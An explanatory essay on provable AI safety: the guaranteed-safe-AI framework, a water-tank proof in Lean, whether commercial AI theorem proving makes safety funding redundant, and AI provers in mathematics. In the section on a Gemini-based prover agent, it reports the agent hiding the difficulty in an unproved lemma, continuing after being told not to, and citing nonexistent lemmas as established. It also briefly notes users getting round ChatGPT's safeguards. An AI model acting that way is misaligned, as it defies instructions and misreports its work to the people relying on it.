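# Whether provable AI safety is neglected given commercial investment in AI theorem proving

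## The parts of a safety guarantee and what a theorem prover supplies

Provable AI safety research aims to give mathematical guarantees that AI systems, or their outputs, are safe. It draws on formal methods, which use mathematical logic to specify systems and prove things about them. Engineers already apply these methods to aircraft controllers, computer chips and a few operating systems. Most AI safety work instead relies on testing, in which people look for inputs that make a system misbehave and developers fix the problems found. Since 2025, AI laboratories and venture-backed startups have invested large sums in software that proves theorems and verifies code. Whether safety-motivated funding still adds anything depends partly on how much of a safety guarantee this software can supply.

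### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out what a guarantee consists of. They start from a complaint about testing, which is that testers can miss serious faults. OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, and users got round its safeguards within a day. For safety-critical AI they want a quantitative guarantee, and they build it from three parts:

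- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which is a mathematical description of the effects that people are willing to accept;
- a verifier, which produces evidence that the system meets the specification, provided that the world behaves as the world model describes.

Newcomers tend to overlook the world model. Without one, a proof can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs, but harm usually comes from the effects those outputs have in the world. For example, a chemistry program outputs a formula, but whether the molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells.

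In the formal definition, π is the system's policy, the rule by which it picks actions. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, because the modeller may not know which distribution is right. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the set include too many distributions rather than too few. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m). A system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls within a permitted range, which a society would ideally set by collective deliberation. The evidence may be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on the true value with more computing time.

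### A water tank

A small example has all of these parts. A tank overflows if its level x rises above 10. Each hour a pump adds an amount u and users draw an amount d between 0 and 2, so the level an hour later is x + u − d. The specification is that x ≤ 10 at every hour. The controller is a one-line program that sets u = 3 if x ≤ 7 and u = 0 otherwise.

Here the policy is the controller, and the world model maps x and u to every level x + u − d with d between 0 and 2. The model assigns no probabilities to d, since nobody claims to know how much water the users will want. ψ is 1 if the level stays at or below 10 in every case the model allows, and 0 otherwise.

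The proof is by induction. If the tank starts at 10 or below, it is enough to show that whenever the level is at most 10 in one hour, it is also at most 10 in the next.

- If x ≤ 7, the pump adds 3 and the users draw at least 0, so the next level is at most 7 + 3 − 0 = 10.
- If x lies above 7 but not above 10, the pump adds nothing, so the next level is x − d, which is at most x and so at most 10.

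These two cases cover every level, every pattern of use and every future hour, which no run of tests can do. Suppose a programmer types 7.01 instead of 7. The tank then overflows only if the level is between 7 and 7.01 in an hour when the users draw less than 0.01. A tester could run the controller for months without seeing this happen, but the proof fails at its first case because 7.01 + 3 is more than 10.

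Now suppose the tank has no lid and rain adds 1 in a wet hour. If the level starts at x = 7 and nobody draws water, the pump adds 3, the rain adds 1, and the level reaches 11. The proof contains no mistake, but it relies on the premise that the next level is x + u − d, which is false for this tank because the formula leaves out rain.

If the model includes up to 1 unit of rain in any hour, lowering the threshold to 6 prevents overflow when the pump runs, since 6 + 3 + 1 = 10. But with the pump off, a full tank still rises to 11 in a wet hour when nobody draws water, and no pump setting can prevent that. The engineers must fit an overflow drain or justify assuming less rain. A theorem prover could help expose the problem, but only after someone had added rain to the model.

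The specification also has gaps. It covers only the volume of water, so it is satisfied by a tank of contaminated water, or by a controller that never runs the pump and leaves users without drinking water.

### Proof assistants and kernels

A proof assistant is a program in which people or machines write statements and proofs in a formal language, so that a computer can check them. Lean, which doubles as a programming language, is a prominent one. A presentation from Lean (2026) puts its installations at more than 250,000 and lists Amazon's cloud division, Google and Microsoft among its industrial users. The inductive step for the tank takes three lines in Lean:

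```
theorem tank_step (x d : ℝ) (hx : x ≤ 10) (hd : 0 ≤ d) :
    x + (if x ≤ 7 then (3 : ℝ) else 0) - d ≤ 10 := by
  split_ifs <;> linarith
```

The first two lines are the statement that, for any real numbers x and d, if x is at most 10 and d is at least 0, then the next level is at most 10. The last line runs two tactics, which are small programs that look for proofs. One splits the proof into the controller's two cases, and the other searches for a combination of the known inequalities that proves the desired one.

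A proof is a string of symbols, and finding one is hard because the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with the length allowed (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023, *Provably safe systems*). An alphabet of fifty symbols gives about 10^170 strings of length 100. Checking a given string takes one pass through it, to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. The checker for Metamath, an older proof system, has only 300 lines of code, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

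Proof assistants exploit this difference by separating the search for a proof from the check. A small program called the kernel does little except check each step against the rules of the logic. A tactic that searches for a proof can be as complex as its programmers like, because its output is a complete proof in the kernel's minimal language, and the kernel rejects any proof with an invalid step. According to the Lean manual, bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten the soundness of the whole system.

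This design meets the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. Paulson (2022) explains in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that the proof assistant stores the full low-level proof so that a sceptic can check it later with an independent program. The checker stays small even though the proof may run to megabytes. Lean's kernel is small enough for outsiders to write their own version. The developer ammkrn says in *What is the kernel?* that this takes more than an afternoon but is within reach of an amateur. Several people have done it, in more than one programming language, and a disagreement between two kernels points to a bug in one of them.

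Nobody therefore needs to trust whatever found the proof. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, point out that this suits AI provers, which are AI systems that search for proofs that a proof assistant then checks. An AI system can produce a useful proof even if its developers neither understand nor trust it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is much harder to find than to recognise. In their view, people need to understand only the few hundred lines of the checker, not the AI system or even the proof.

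They still need to understand the statement. According to the Lean manual, Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement". *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using formal methods to supervise AI, argues that as machine-made arguments outgrow what experts can review, people will still have to check that the formal theorem is the one they meant. For the tank, that means reading the first two lines of the Lean code and asking whether x + u − d describes the real tank. The kernel doesn't check this, so it would accept the same theorem whether or not rain could get into the tank.

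### Two gaps

The mistyped 7.01 and the rain both flood the yard, but a proof can rule out only the typing error. That error belongs to the spec-implementation gap, the difference between what the specification requires and what the system does, which a proof closes. A proof does not narrow the world-spec gap, which is the difference between the specification and what people want, or between the world model and what is true. The rain belongs to this second gap because the world model was false, and the contaminated water does because the specification was incomplete.

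Systems engineers call the work of closing these gaps verification and validation. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities that grew out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, describes verification as "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?" It uses "assurance" for the whole process of determining whether a system performs as intended, which includes both.

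A proof closes the gap between specification and implementation only down to the level at which it describes the machine. In a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software-testing specialist Zac Hatfield-Dodds distinguished four layers: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. He saw a substantial difficulty between each layer and the next. A Lean proof about the tank's controller concerns the program as written. To extend it to the program that runs on the pump's chip, one must also trust the compiler, as ammkrn notes in *Type Checking in Lean 4*. Failures below the level of the proof do occur. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, found during tests of a verified compression program.

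For the world-spec gap, Dalrymple and colleagues quantify how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. A stronger prover does not change ε. Suppose the chance of rain is one in a thousand in any hour. Over a day, the proof guarantees that the tank will meet its specification with probability at least 0.999^24, or about 98 percent. Over a year of 8,760 hours, the guaranteed probability falls below 0.02 percent. The tank may do better than that, since many wet hours cause no overflow, but the proof does not show that it will.

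Critics of the framework object that the world may be too complex for any adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. In the tank example, the model is written out as x + u − d, so an inspector can read it and ask about the weather. A record of successful test runs from a dry summer would not prompt that question. However, someone still has to inspect the model and know the local rainfall.

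Some safety requirements are much harder to specify formally than others. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but they set aside "don't drive humanity extinct" as much harder. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found that automatic translations of plain-language requirements into formal language are mostly well formed but often wrong in meaning.

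Dalrymple and colleagues grade the three parts of a guarantee on separate scales. The verifier scale runs from no quantitative guarantee to a proof short enough for people to read. The specification scale runs from no specification to a complete encoding of everything that humans might want. The tank's proof is at the top of the verifier scale, but its specification, a hand-written formula for one limited property, is in the middle of the specification scale. Better proof search moves a system up the verifier scale. It may help indirectly with the other parts, since Dalrymple and colleagues expect more capable AI to propose and criticise specifications, but that is a different use of AI from finding proofs.

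### Three aims under one name

People use "provable safety" to mean at least three things: proving properties of a neural network, of ordinary code, or of an AI system's effects on the physical world. The tank can illustrate each.

A neural network that has learned from data how much to pump could replace the one-line controller. Proving that the tank stays within its limit would then mean showing that x + u ≤ 10 for every level x from 0 to 10, where u is the output of a long calculation with the network's learned numbers. A large language model has billions of such numbers. Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of language models are far too messy for easy formal verification, and they expect that powerful systems deployed with proofs will generally not be neural networks. Instead, networks would discover the algorithms, write them as ordinary programs and supply the proofs.

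An easier approach is to put a gate after the network instead of analyzing the network itself. The network proposes a pump setting, and the gate, a few lines of ordinary code, allows it if x + u ≤ 10 and otherwise switches the pump off. The proof then only has to cover the gate, and it holds whatever the network proposes. Dalrymple and colleagues' framework likewise doesn't require the AI system to be interpretable or developed in any particular way.

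The same kind of proof covers code that an AI system writes and much of the computing infrastructure around it. One of their examples is translation from one programming language to another, where the old program supplies most of the specification and the world model is just a set of limits on the inputs and on what an attacker can do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the security field, likewise recommends proofs about the infrastructure used to train and run AI. It concedes that formal verification cannot eliminate all risks, but argues that securing only the parts people can formally define would still leave AI agents much less to exploit.

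However, the gate uses the original model of the tank, so it fails in the rain as the old controller did. Proving something about the yard, and not just the code, requires an accurate account of rain, drains and users. The difference is clearer in another example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a machine that synthesises DNA to order. One can prove that its software rejects every sequence on a fixed list of pathogens by reasoning about the code alone, but proving that no sequence it accepts could help someone make a pathogen requires a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease, which has to come from biology.

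*The Singapore Consensus* says that formal verification can guarantee, under stated assumptions, that AI-written code, the software around a model or the measures that contain it meet precise specifications. However, it also says that the models and methods of 2025 did not allow strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable AI of the day.

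## What "neglected" means and the argument that safety funding is redundant

Donors who compare causes often ask how neglected each one is, meaning how few resources already go to it, to help estimate what one more dollar or researcher would achieve. One argument against funding provable AI safety is that companies now spend large sums on AI theorem proving, so the field is crowded and donors should go elsewhere. Whether that conclusion follows depends on how neglectedness works as a measure and on what the companies are buying.

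### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out the measure in a quantitative form. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice, and it built on an earlier version by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. The good done by one more dollar is the product of three factors:

- scale, the good done for each percent of the problem solved;
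- solvability, often called tractability, the percent of the problem solved for each percent increase in resources;
- neglectedness, the percent increase in resources that one more dollar represents.

The percentages cancel in the multiplication, leaving the good done per dollar. Neglectedness depends only on how much others spend. If a field spends $1 million, another $10,000 increases its spending by 1 percent, but if it spends $100 million, the same sum increases it by 0.01 percent. 80,000 Hours scores neglectedness on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase in spending lowers the score by two points. A problem with direct spending of $10 million a year scores 8, and one with $1 billion scores 4. If the two problems are equal in scale and solvability, a dollar does a hundred times as much good in the field with less spending.

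That comparison assumes that a given percentage increase buys about as much progress in a large field as in a small one. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, gives a reason to expect this. A research field contains many unlike problems, some far cheaper to solve than others, and people tend to take the best and cheapest opportunities first. Returns then grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested. If V is the value a field has produced, F is the total resources it has received and k is a constant, then

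V = k · ln F, so the next unit is worth k/F.

A tenfold increase in spending therefore makes the next dollar one-tenth as valuable. Each doubling of spending adds the same value, k · ln 2 (about 0.69k), whether the field starts from $1 million or $1 billion.

If resources grow exponentially, the formula predicts steady progress, because the logarithm of resources then grows linearly. Cotton-Barratt points to American drug approvals, which have risen roughly linearly while spending on drug research grew exponentially, though he grants that other causes may contribute. Nicholas Rescher had inferred the same law in 1978 from the pace of first-rate scientific discoveries. The formula is an approximation that fails at the extremes, where returns may be higher than it predicts in a very young field and lower in a nearly exhausted one.

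Neglectedness describes what others spend, whereas funding is redundant if someone else would have done the same work without it, well enough and soon enough. Cotton-Barratt observes that if nobody does a piece of research now, someone will probably do it later, so the value of doing it now is the extra progress it brings at each later date.

Suppose a field has received 100 units of resources and the total doubles every year. A donor who adds 1 unit raises the total to 101, which the other funders would have reached in about five days, so under the logarithmic rule the donation brings progress forward by that much. By the time the total reaches 1,000, the lead has shrunk to half a day. Adding the same unit when the total was 1 would have brought progress forward by a year. The forecast of commercial spending therefore matters as much as its present level.

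### Criticisms of the heuristic

An area may be neglected because work in it does not succeed. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* expresses this objection in a simple model. A cause's impact is (a + u) · ln r, where r is what other people spend on it, a is its importance and tractability as the donor judges them, and u is whatever the donor has missed. One more dollar is therefore worth (a + u)/r.

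Suppose two causes look equally good to the donor, with a = 10 for each, and other funders spend 1 on the first and 10 on the second. If the donor ignores u, a dollar is worth 10 in the first and 1 in the second. But if the other funders know that the first cause has a hidden flaw, so that u = −9 there and 0 in the second, a dollar is worth 1 in both. The first cause looked ten times better only because the other funders knew about the flaw and spent less on it. If every other funder shares the donor's values and is well informed, they move money around until the next dollar does equal good in every funded cause, and they leave the worst causes unfunded.

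80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only where others neglect an area "for bad reasons", but says such reasons are common. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* recommends looking for them, for example by asking whether other funders have different values. Companies, unlike safety donors, need revenue, so they will underfund work that mainly benefits people who are not their customers, however effective it is. Low commercial spending on such work is therefore weak evidence that it is ineffective. Low spending by universities and charities, which do not need to sell anything, would be more worrying.

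Other critics doubt that returns always diminish. *A cause can be too neglected* points to set-up costs, which can make the first dollars in an empty area worth less than later ones. In an Effective Altruism Forum essay, Donny Feng argues that many fields follow an S-shaped curve, progressing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. One of his examples is solar power. Investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar supplied only about 7 percent of the world's electricity, and further spending was still bringing costs down. This is a fair case against using total spending as the only guide, but it does not show how much one donor's dollar matters among hundreds of billions.

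*Against neglectedness* describes problems where most of the value comes only when the last piece is in place, such as eradicating a disease or inventing a vaccine. Someone has to do all the work, including the hard parts at the end, so each unit of work contributes equally and the order matters little. A safety guarantee is somewhat like this. The water-tank proof doesn't protect anyone's yard until the world model accurately includes the rain and someone changes the controller or fits a drain.

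*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (2025) defends the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework on the grounds that its formal version applies the chain rule from calculus, so it holds for a returns curve of any shape and does not assume diminishing returns. The algebra is right, but the framework is of little use until somebody has estimated the curve. A donor who treats solvability as roughly constant and ranks causes by how little others spend is again assuming diminishing returns.

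Estimates of neglectedness also depend on how broadly one defines the problem. *ITN 201* (2025), a guide to errors in such estimates, warns against using a broad definition to measure importance and a narrow one to measure spending. An advocate of provable safety would make this mistake by counting the whole value of avoiding an AI disaster but only the money for projects described as "provable safety". A sceptic can make the reverse mistake by treating all commercial investment in theorem proving as spending on every part of a safety guarantee, including parts it does not fund. The guide recommends choosing which activity's spending to count, then estimating only the value that activity could produce.

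A crowded field can contain small, underfunded activities. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* gives the example of climate change, which gets a lot of attention although few organisations work on preserving rainforests. It concedes that solutions are harder to list than problems, and that nobody can list solutions people haven't thought of yet. *ITN 201* warns that others may have already tried a neglected approach and dropped it. It also advises extra care with work that machines are likely to take over as soon as they can, because it may attract a lot of investment later.

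It is also hard to decide how to count commercial theorem proving when assessing neglectedness. 80,000 Hours distinguishes direct effort, by people trying to solve a problem, from indirect effort, by people who help solve it while pursuing something else. For example, little money goes directly to preventing the causes of ageing, but the much larger budget for ordinary biomedical research probably accounts for most of the progress. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort under neglectedness, then lowers the solvability score because the indirect workers will already have tried many of the promising approaches. A company that builds an AI prover to sell verified software is making an indirect effort. How much this should lower the solvability score for provable safety depends on how much of the work needed for provable safety the company does.

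### Substitutes and complements

The formula k/F treats every unit in a field as the same, which gives the right answer for a donor whose money buys what the companies' money buys. But a guarantee needs several inputs, and a donor can choose among them. Let P be the amount of work on proof search and its tools, and let S be the amount of work on specifications. The arithmetic would be the same if S were work on world models. P and S both start at 4, then companies raise P to 100 while S stays at 4.

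Two inputs are substitutes if one can replace the other. The value of the field might then be ln(P + S), because only the total counts. The value of a little more S is the derivative, 1/(P + S), which falls from 1/8 (0.125) to 1/104 (about 0.01) after the companies' investment. The redundancy argument depends on this result, in which additional money for specification loses more than nine tenths of its value even though nobody has written another specification.

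Two inputs are complements if more of each makes the other more valuable. A reply from 80,000 Hours below *Against neglectedness* proposed modelling funding and talent as the product of their square roots, so that a rise in funding alone can increase what one more person achieves. Applied to proof (P) and specification (S), the formula gives a value of √(P · S). If both start at 4 and the companies raise P to 100, the value of a little more S, ½√(P/S), rises from 0.5 to 2.5, while the value of a little more P, ½√(S/P), falls from 0.5 to 0.1. A donor who had no reason to prefer either input before the investment would then get 25 times as much value from a little more specification as from the same amount of proof.

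In the most extreme case, the value is the smaller of the two numbers, min(P, S). A theorem prover with nothing to prove is useless, and so is a specification that nobody can check. When P and S are both 4, increasing only one of them adds no value. When P is 100 and S is lower, each unit of S adds one unit of value until S reaches 100, while increasing P adds none.

The rise from 0.5 to 2.5 depends on value growing in proportion to the combined input. If the combined input instead has logarithmic returns, as Cotton-Barratt's law would suggest, the value is ln√(P · S), which equals ½ ln P + ½ ln S. The marginal value of S is then 1/(2S), or 0.125, regardless of P, so commercial spending does not change the case for funding specifications.

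| Value of the field (S = 4 throughout) | Worth of more S at P = 4 | Worth of more S at P = 100 | Worth of more P at P = 4 | Worth of more P at P = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes, ln(P + S) | 0.125 | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.01 |
| Complements, √(P · S) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Complements with logarithmic returns, ln√(P · S) | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.005 |
| Bottleneck, min(P, S) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

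The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. In every row, more proof is worth the same or less after the companies' investment, and in the first three rows it is worth much less. The effect on specification varies by row, and specification loses most of its value only if the inputs are substitutes.

Real inputs may not fit any row neatly. A theorem prover cannot add rain to a model of a water tank that omits it, which suggests that proof and specification are complements. But the same companies may also develop AI that drafts specifications, and then S would rise along with P. If both reach 100, the marginal value of S falls from 2.5 back to 0.5 under the plain square-root formula, and from 0.125 to 0.005 with logarithmic returns. So safety money could become redundant even if proof and specification are complements, provided that companies supply both.

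### The redundancy argument

With these distinctions, the case against further safety funding for formal methods has four premises:

1. Companies spend heavily on AI provers and verified code, and they will go on doing so.
2. Proof is the input that provable safety lacked.
3. Safety researchers can use what the companies build.
4. The other inputs, mainly specifications, world models and assurance, will come from the same companies or are not worth buying.

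The conclusion is that more safety money adds little.

Without premise 4, the argument supports only the conclusion that safety donors should stop funding general-purpose proof search. A donor could accept this and fund specifications instead. Extending the conclusion to the whole field requires premise 4, unless premise 2 means that proof was the only missing input. In that case, the other inputs are already plentiful, and the guarantee is complete once proofs are easy to produce.

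Premise 4 combines two different claims. The first is that companies will produce good specifications and world models in the course of their business. The second is that no amount of money will produce a useful formal statement of what people want from a powerful AI system. If the second claim is true, safety funding for specifications is wasted whether or not companies invest, so that claim is an objection to the provable safety research programme itself.

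The premises also matter separately because donors would spend differently depending on which one is false. If companies lose interest in proof, donors may have to pay for provers themselves. If companies keep their tools closed, donors could pay for open versions, and if the tools work badly on safety problems, donors could pay to adapt them. If companies supply proof but leave the rest of the work undone, donors should fund that work.

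### Earlier versions of the argument

Parts of the argument predate the commercial investment. In 2020 Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours listed formal verification among promising careers, reasoning that proof assistants were not yet highly developed and that improving them might help with AI safety and computer security. This is close to premise 2, since it treats the tools as what was in short supply.

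Quinn Dougherty, a programmer who worked with proof assistants, examined the suggestion on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021 and asked, "Is altruistic pressure needed?" Dougherty wrote that people who want money or status may do some crucial jobs well enough, and that the answer depended on regulation. Altruists would not need to work on implementation if governments or standards bodies imposed and enforced strict rules on AI. If the rules were weak or missing, altruists might matter at every stage, partly by building better tools where the market failed to. In the current argument, the commercial demand comes from investors instead of regulators.

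Dougherty was also pessimistic for other reasons, and put the probability that improving verification tools is not a path to preventing an AI catastrophe at between two thirds and three quarters. This was mainly because the most likely disasters did not seem to depend on whether a program exactly met its specification. In support, Dougherty quoted Tony Hoare, a pioneer of formal methods, who wrote in 1995 that software failures had nearly always come from poor analysis of requirements or poor management. If that is still true, a lack of proof was never the main problem, and premise 2 is false.

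Dougherty also quoted Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano thought that working out which formal contract, or specification, a system should satisfy was relevant to alignment, but he was "less excited about improving our ability to formally verify" that it satisfied one. His view supports cutting safety funding for proof even if no companies worked on it, but counts against cutting funding for specifications.

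One commenter on Dougherty's post, who had worked both on machine learning for formal verification and on alignment, thought that most altruists who would be good at formal verification would be nearly as good at direct alignment work and would achieve more there. Because this argument is about scarce people, it would hold even if companies spent nothing on proof. It is also a reason not to measure neglectedness by money alone. Feng similarly argues that a field can have plenty of funding but lack people with particular skills, since a donor can move money quickly while training a specialist takes years.

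A commenter on the LessWrong post *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* thought that making proven-correct software practical was much easier than solving many other parts of alignment, and expected it to happen in any future where people succeed in building aligned AI. This prediction leaves open who would pay for the work and whether it would be done early enough.

The most direct statement of this argument came in a short exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026. A mathematics student in Bonn asked for $5,000 to spend six months organising training for 15 to 20 graduate mathematicians, who would write proofs in Lean. The proofs would go into Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and serve as training data for AI provers. The student argued that such data barely existed above undergraduate level and that checked proofs could make mathematical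 AI trustworthy.

A commenter replied that startups such as Axiom and Harmonic were already working on mathematical AI with Lean, apparently without interest in AI safety. The commenter found it unclear why the same goals needed non-profit money, and also asked what anyone would use such a machine for and which mathematical questions it should tackle.

The reply is a strong argument against the proposal it addressed. Prover companies already want training data for their provers, so the donor's money would buy nearly the same thing as theirs. Extending the argument to specifications or world models would take more support. The commenter's question about uses counts against extending it, because if nobody knows what to prove about an AI system, then proof is not the scarce input. The commenter did grant that Lean might somehow reduce the risk, but found that the student had not made the case.

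### Evidence that would bear on each premise

Premise 1 depends on how much companies spend on proof, rather than on AI that reasons in ordinary language, and on whether that spending will last. Money from customers who pay for verified code is a better sign that it will last than money from investors who hope such customers will appear. Companies that use mathematics mainly to demonstrate their models' abilities could lose interest once the demonstrations have served their purpose.

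Testing premise 2 requires evidence about where projects get stuck. If proof was the missing input, there should be projects that had a finished specification and an adequate world model and lacked only a proof. Failures of verified systems are also evidence, because a better prover would not have prevented those caused by a gap between the specification and the real world.

Safety researchers' access to commercial provers depends on prices, licences and whether companies release the tools. The provers' usefulness for safety also depends on whether those that do well on mathematics competitions can handle theorems about controllers, operating systems or neural networks, which may look very different. Trust is less of an obstacle for premise 3 than it would be with most commercial products, because the kernel also checks proofs from closed systems.

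Premise 4 needs separate evidence for each input. For specifications, the relevant evidence is who writes them, who pays for them and whether the customer's interests match those of everyone else the system affects. A bank will pay for a proof that its software handles payments correctly, but it has less reason to pay for a formal statement of harms to strangers. For world models, the question is whether companies build descriptions that a proof can use. For assurance, it is whether anyone independent of the seller checks that a guarantee applies to the deployed system. Testing the pessimistic half of the premise requires a record of whether earlier funding for specifications and models produced anything engineers could use. Funders' choices offer some indirect evidence, since ARIA, a British public research funder, has already reallocated money for provable safety.

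## AI theorem proving in mathematics

In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most prominent open problem in mathematics. AI companies paid for both results. Premise 1 of the redundancy argument is that such spending is heavy and will continue, and premise 3 is that safety researchers can use what it produces. Mathematics is a good place to test both premises because companies have advanced proof search a long way there.

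### How an AI prover works

An AI prover starts from a formal statement of a theorem. In Lean, someone writes the statement and puts `sorry` where the proof should go. This placeholder lets the unfinished file compile, and the prover's task is to replace it with a proof. Lean keeps a list of goals, the claims that still need proof. The prover proposes a tactic, and Lean either returns an error or applies the tactic and updates the list.

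The water-tank theorem shows the process on a small scale. At first there is one goal, that the next level is at most 10. Suppose the prover begins with `linarith`, the tactic that combines inequalities. Lean returns an error, because `linarith` cannot reason about the "if" that describes the controller. The prover then tries `split_ifs`, which succeeds and replaces the goal with two others:

- if x ≤ 7, then x + 3 − d ≤ 10;
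- if x > 7, then x + 0 − d ≤ 10.

With the theorem's assumptions about x and d, `linarith` now proves both. No goals remain, so the proof is complete.

An Olympiad problem needs many more steps, with many possible tactics at each, and trying them blindly would take too long. AlphaProof, one of the two DeepMind systems from 2024, uses a neural network to suggest promising tactics and searches through the partial proofs they lead to. The network learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program attempts a task, receives a score and adjusts itself to make successful behaviour more likely. Lean provides the score by accepting or rejecting each complete proof, so nobody has to mark the attempts, and a plausible but invalid argument receives no credit.

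This training requires a huge supply of formal problems, and people write them slowly. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that DeepMind addressed the shortage by having a version of its Gemini language model translate about 1 million problems, from middle-school exercises to Olympiad questions, into Lean, and that the general training set came to 80 million formal problems. A mistranslated problem does limited harm in training, because the network can still try to prove or refute it, but the error matters when someone wants to rely on the theorem.

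For an especially hard problem, AlphaProof also trains while it is working on the answer, running a new round of reinforcement learning on that problem and variants of it. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a system for geometry, it reached the standard of a silver medallist at the 2024 Olympiad, according to Google DeepMind (2024). Google DeepMind published AlphaProof's method in *Nature* in November 2025.

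Provers handle long proofs by splitting them into lemmas, smaller theorems that together imply the main one. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Problem 125, one of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It concerns the sums formed by adding a number whose base-3 digits are only 0s and 1s to a number whose base-4 digits are only 0s and 1s. The problem is to determine whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive fraction of the whole numbers up to N, however large N gets.

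Their agent guessed that the answer was no, and at first put most of the difficulty into a single lemma, which AlphaProof failed to prove. The agent then split that lemma into two. One stated that the ratio of a power of 3 to a power of 4 can be arbitrarily close to 1, and the other bounded the gaps between the sums at those sizes. AlphaProof proved both and then the original lemma, settling a question open since 1996.

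### A general language model in a loop with Lean

In that example, AlphaProof was only a tool called by an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general language model. Tsoukalas and colleagues wanted to know how much the specialised parts added. Their basic agent is a simple loop in which the model reasons in ordinary language and edits the Lean file, Lean compiles it, and any error message goes back to the model for the next attempt. If a session ends with a `sorry` still in the file, the model adds a note on what it has learned, and the next session starts from there.

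They built three more elaborate versions. One could call AlphaProof on individual goals, another kept a shared pool of partial proofs and developed the best of them, as in an evolutionary algorithm, and the full-featured agent did both. Lean can only pass or fail a proof, so to find the best partial proofs, a cheaper model compared them for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and a rating system like the one used in chess ranked them from these comparisons.

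Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full-featured agent on all 353 open Erdős problems that had Lean statements in a public collection. It solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini had translated all 492 into Lean, and the agent first had to prove that each formal definition produced the sequence's correct opening terms.

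Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars in computing. That figure excludes the failed attempts, which the agent pursued for up to 3,000 sessions each. If each of the 353 attempts had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution. This is still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary, but the higher figure is a better basis for a safety researcher's budget when they don't know in advance which theorems AI can prove.

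The basic agent then solved the same 9 problems. The full-featured agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder ones, but on others it cost about twice as much as the simpler designs. Neither AlphaProof on its own nor the basic loop with smaller Gemini models solved any of the 9. The comparison covers only problems that the full-featured agent had already solved, so it cannot show whether the basic agent would have solved any of the other 344. Even so, it suggests that most of the ability came from the general model and Lean's error messages. Tsoukalas and colleagues had chosen the elaborate design because simple loops did poorly on competition problems when they planned the study, and they attribute the simple loops' improvement partly to better language models.

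In many of the failures, the agent had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and it kept doing so after the researchers told it not to. In others, it relied on nonexistent lemmas that it described as established results. A reader of an informal proof could miss either fault, but in Lean both show up as a remaining `sorry`.

### From Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

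Some early results were less impressive than they looked. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro found proofs of several Erdős problems, and Aristotle, a prover from the startup Harmonic, formalized them in Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that one of the problems had appeared in a 2012 Chinese Olympiad selection test, and that another was open but minor and was solved with known methods.

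Larger results soon followed. On 1 August, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with Lean proofs. On 26 October, the startup Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The translation exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record that had to be resolved.

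The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November, after repeated attempts by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* reported that Claude's attempts at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the Lean code, which has 17 million lines.

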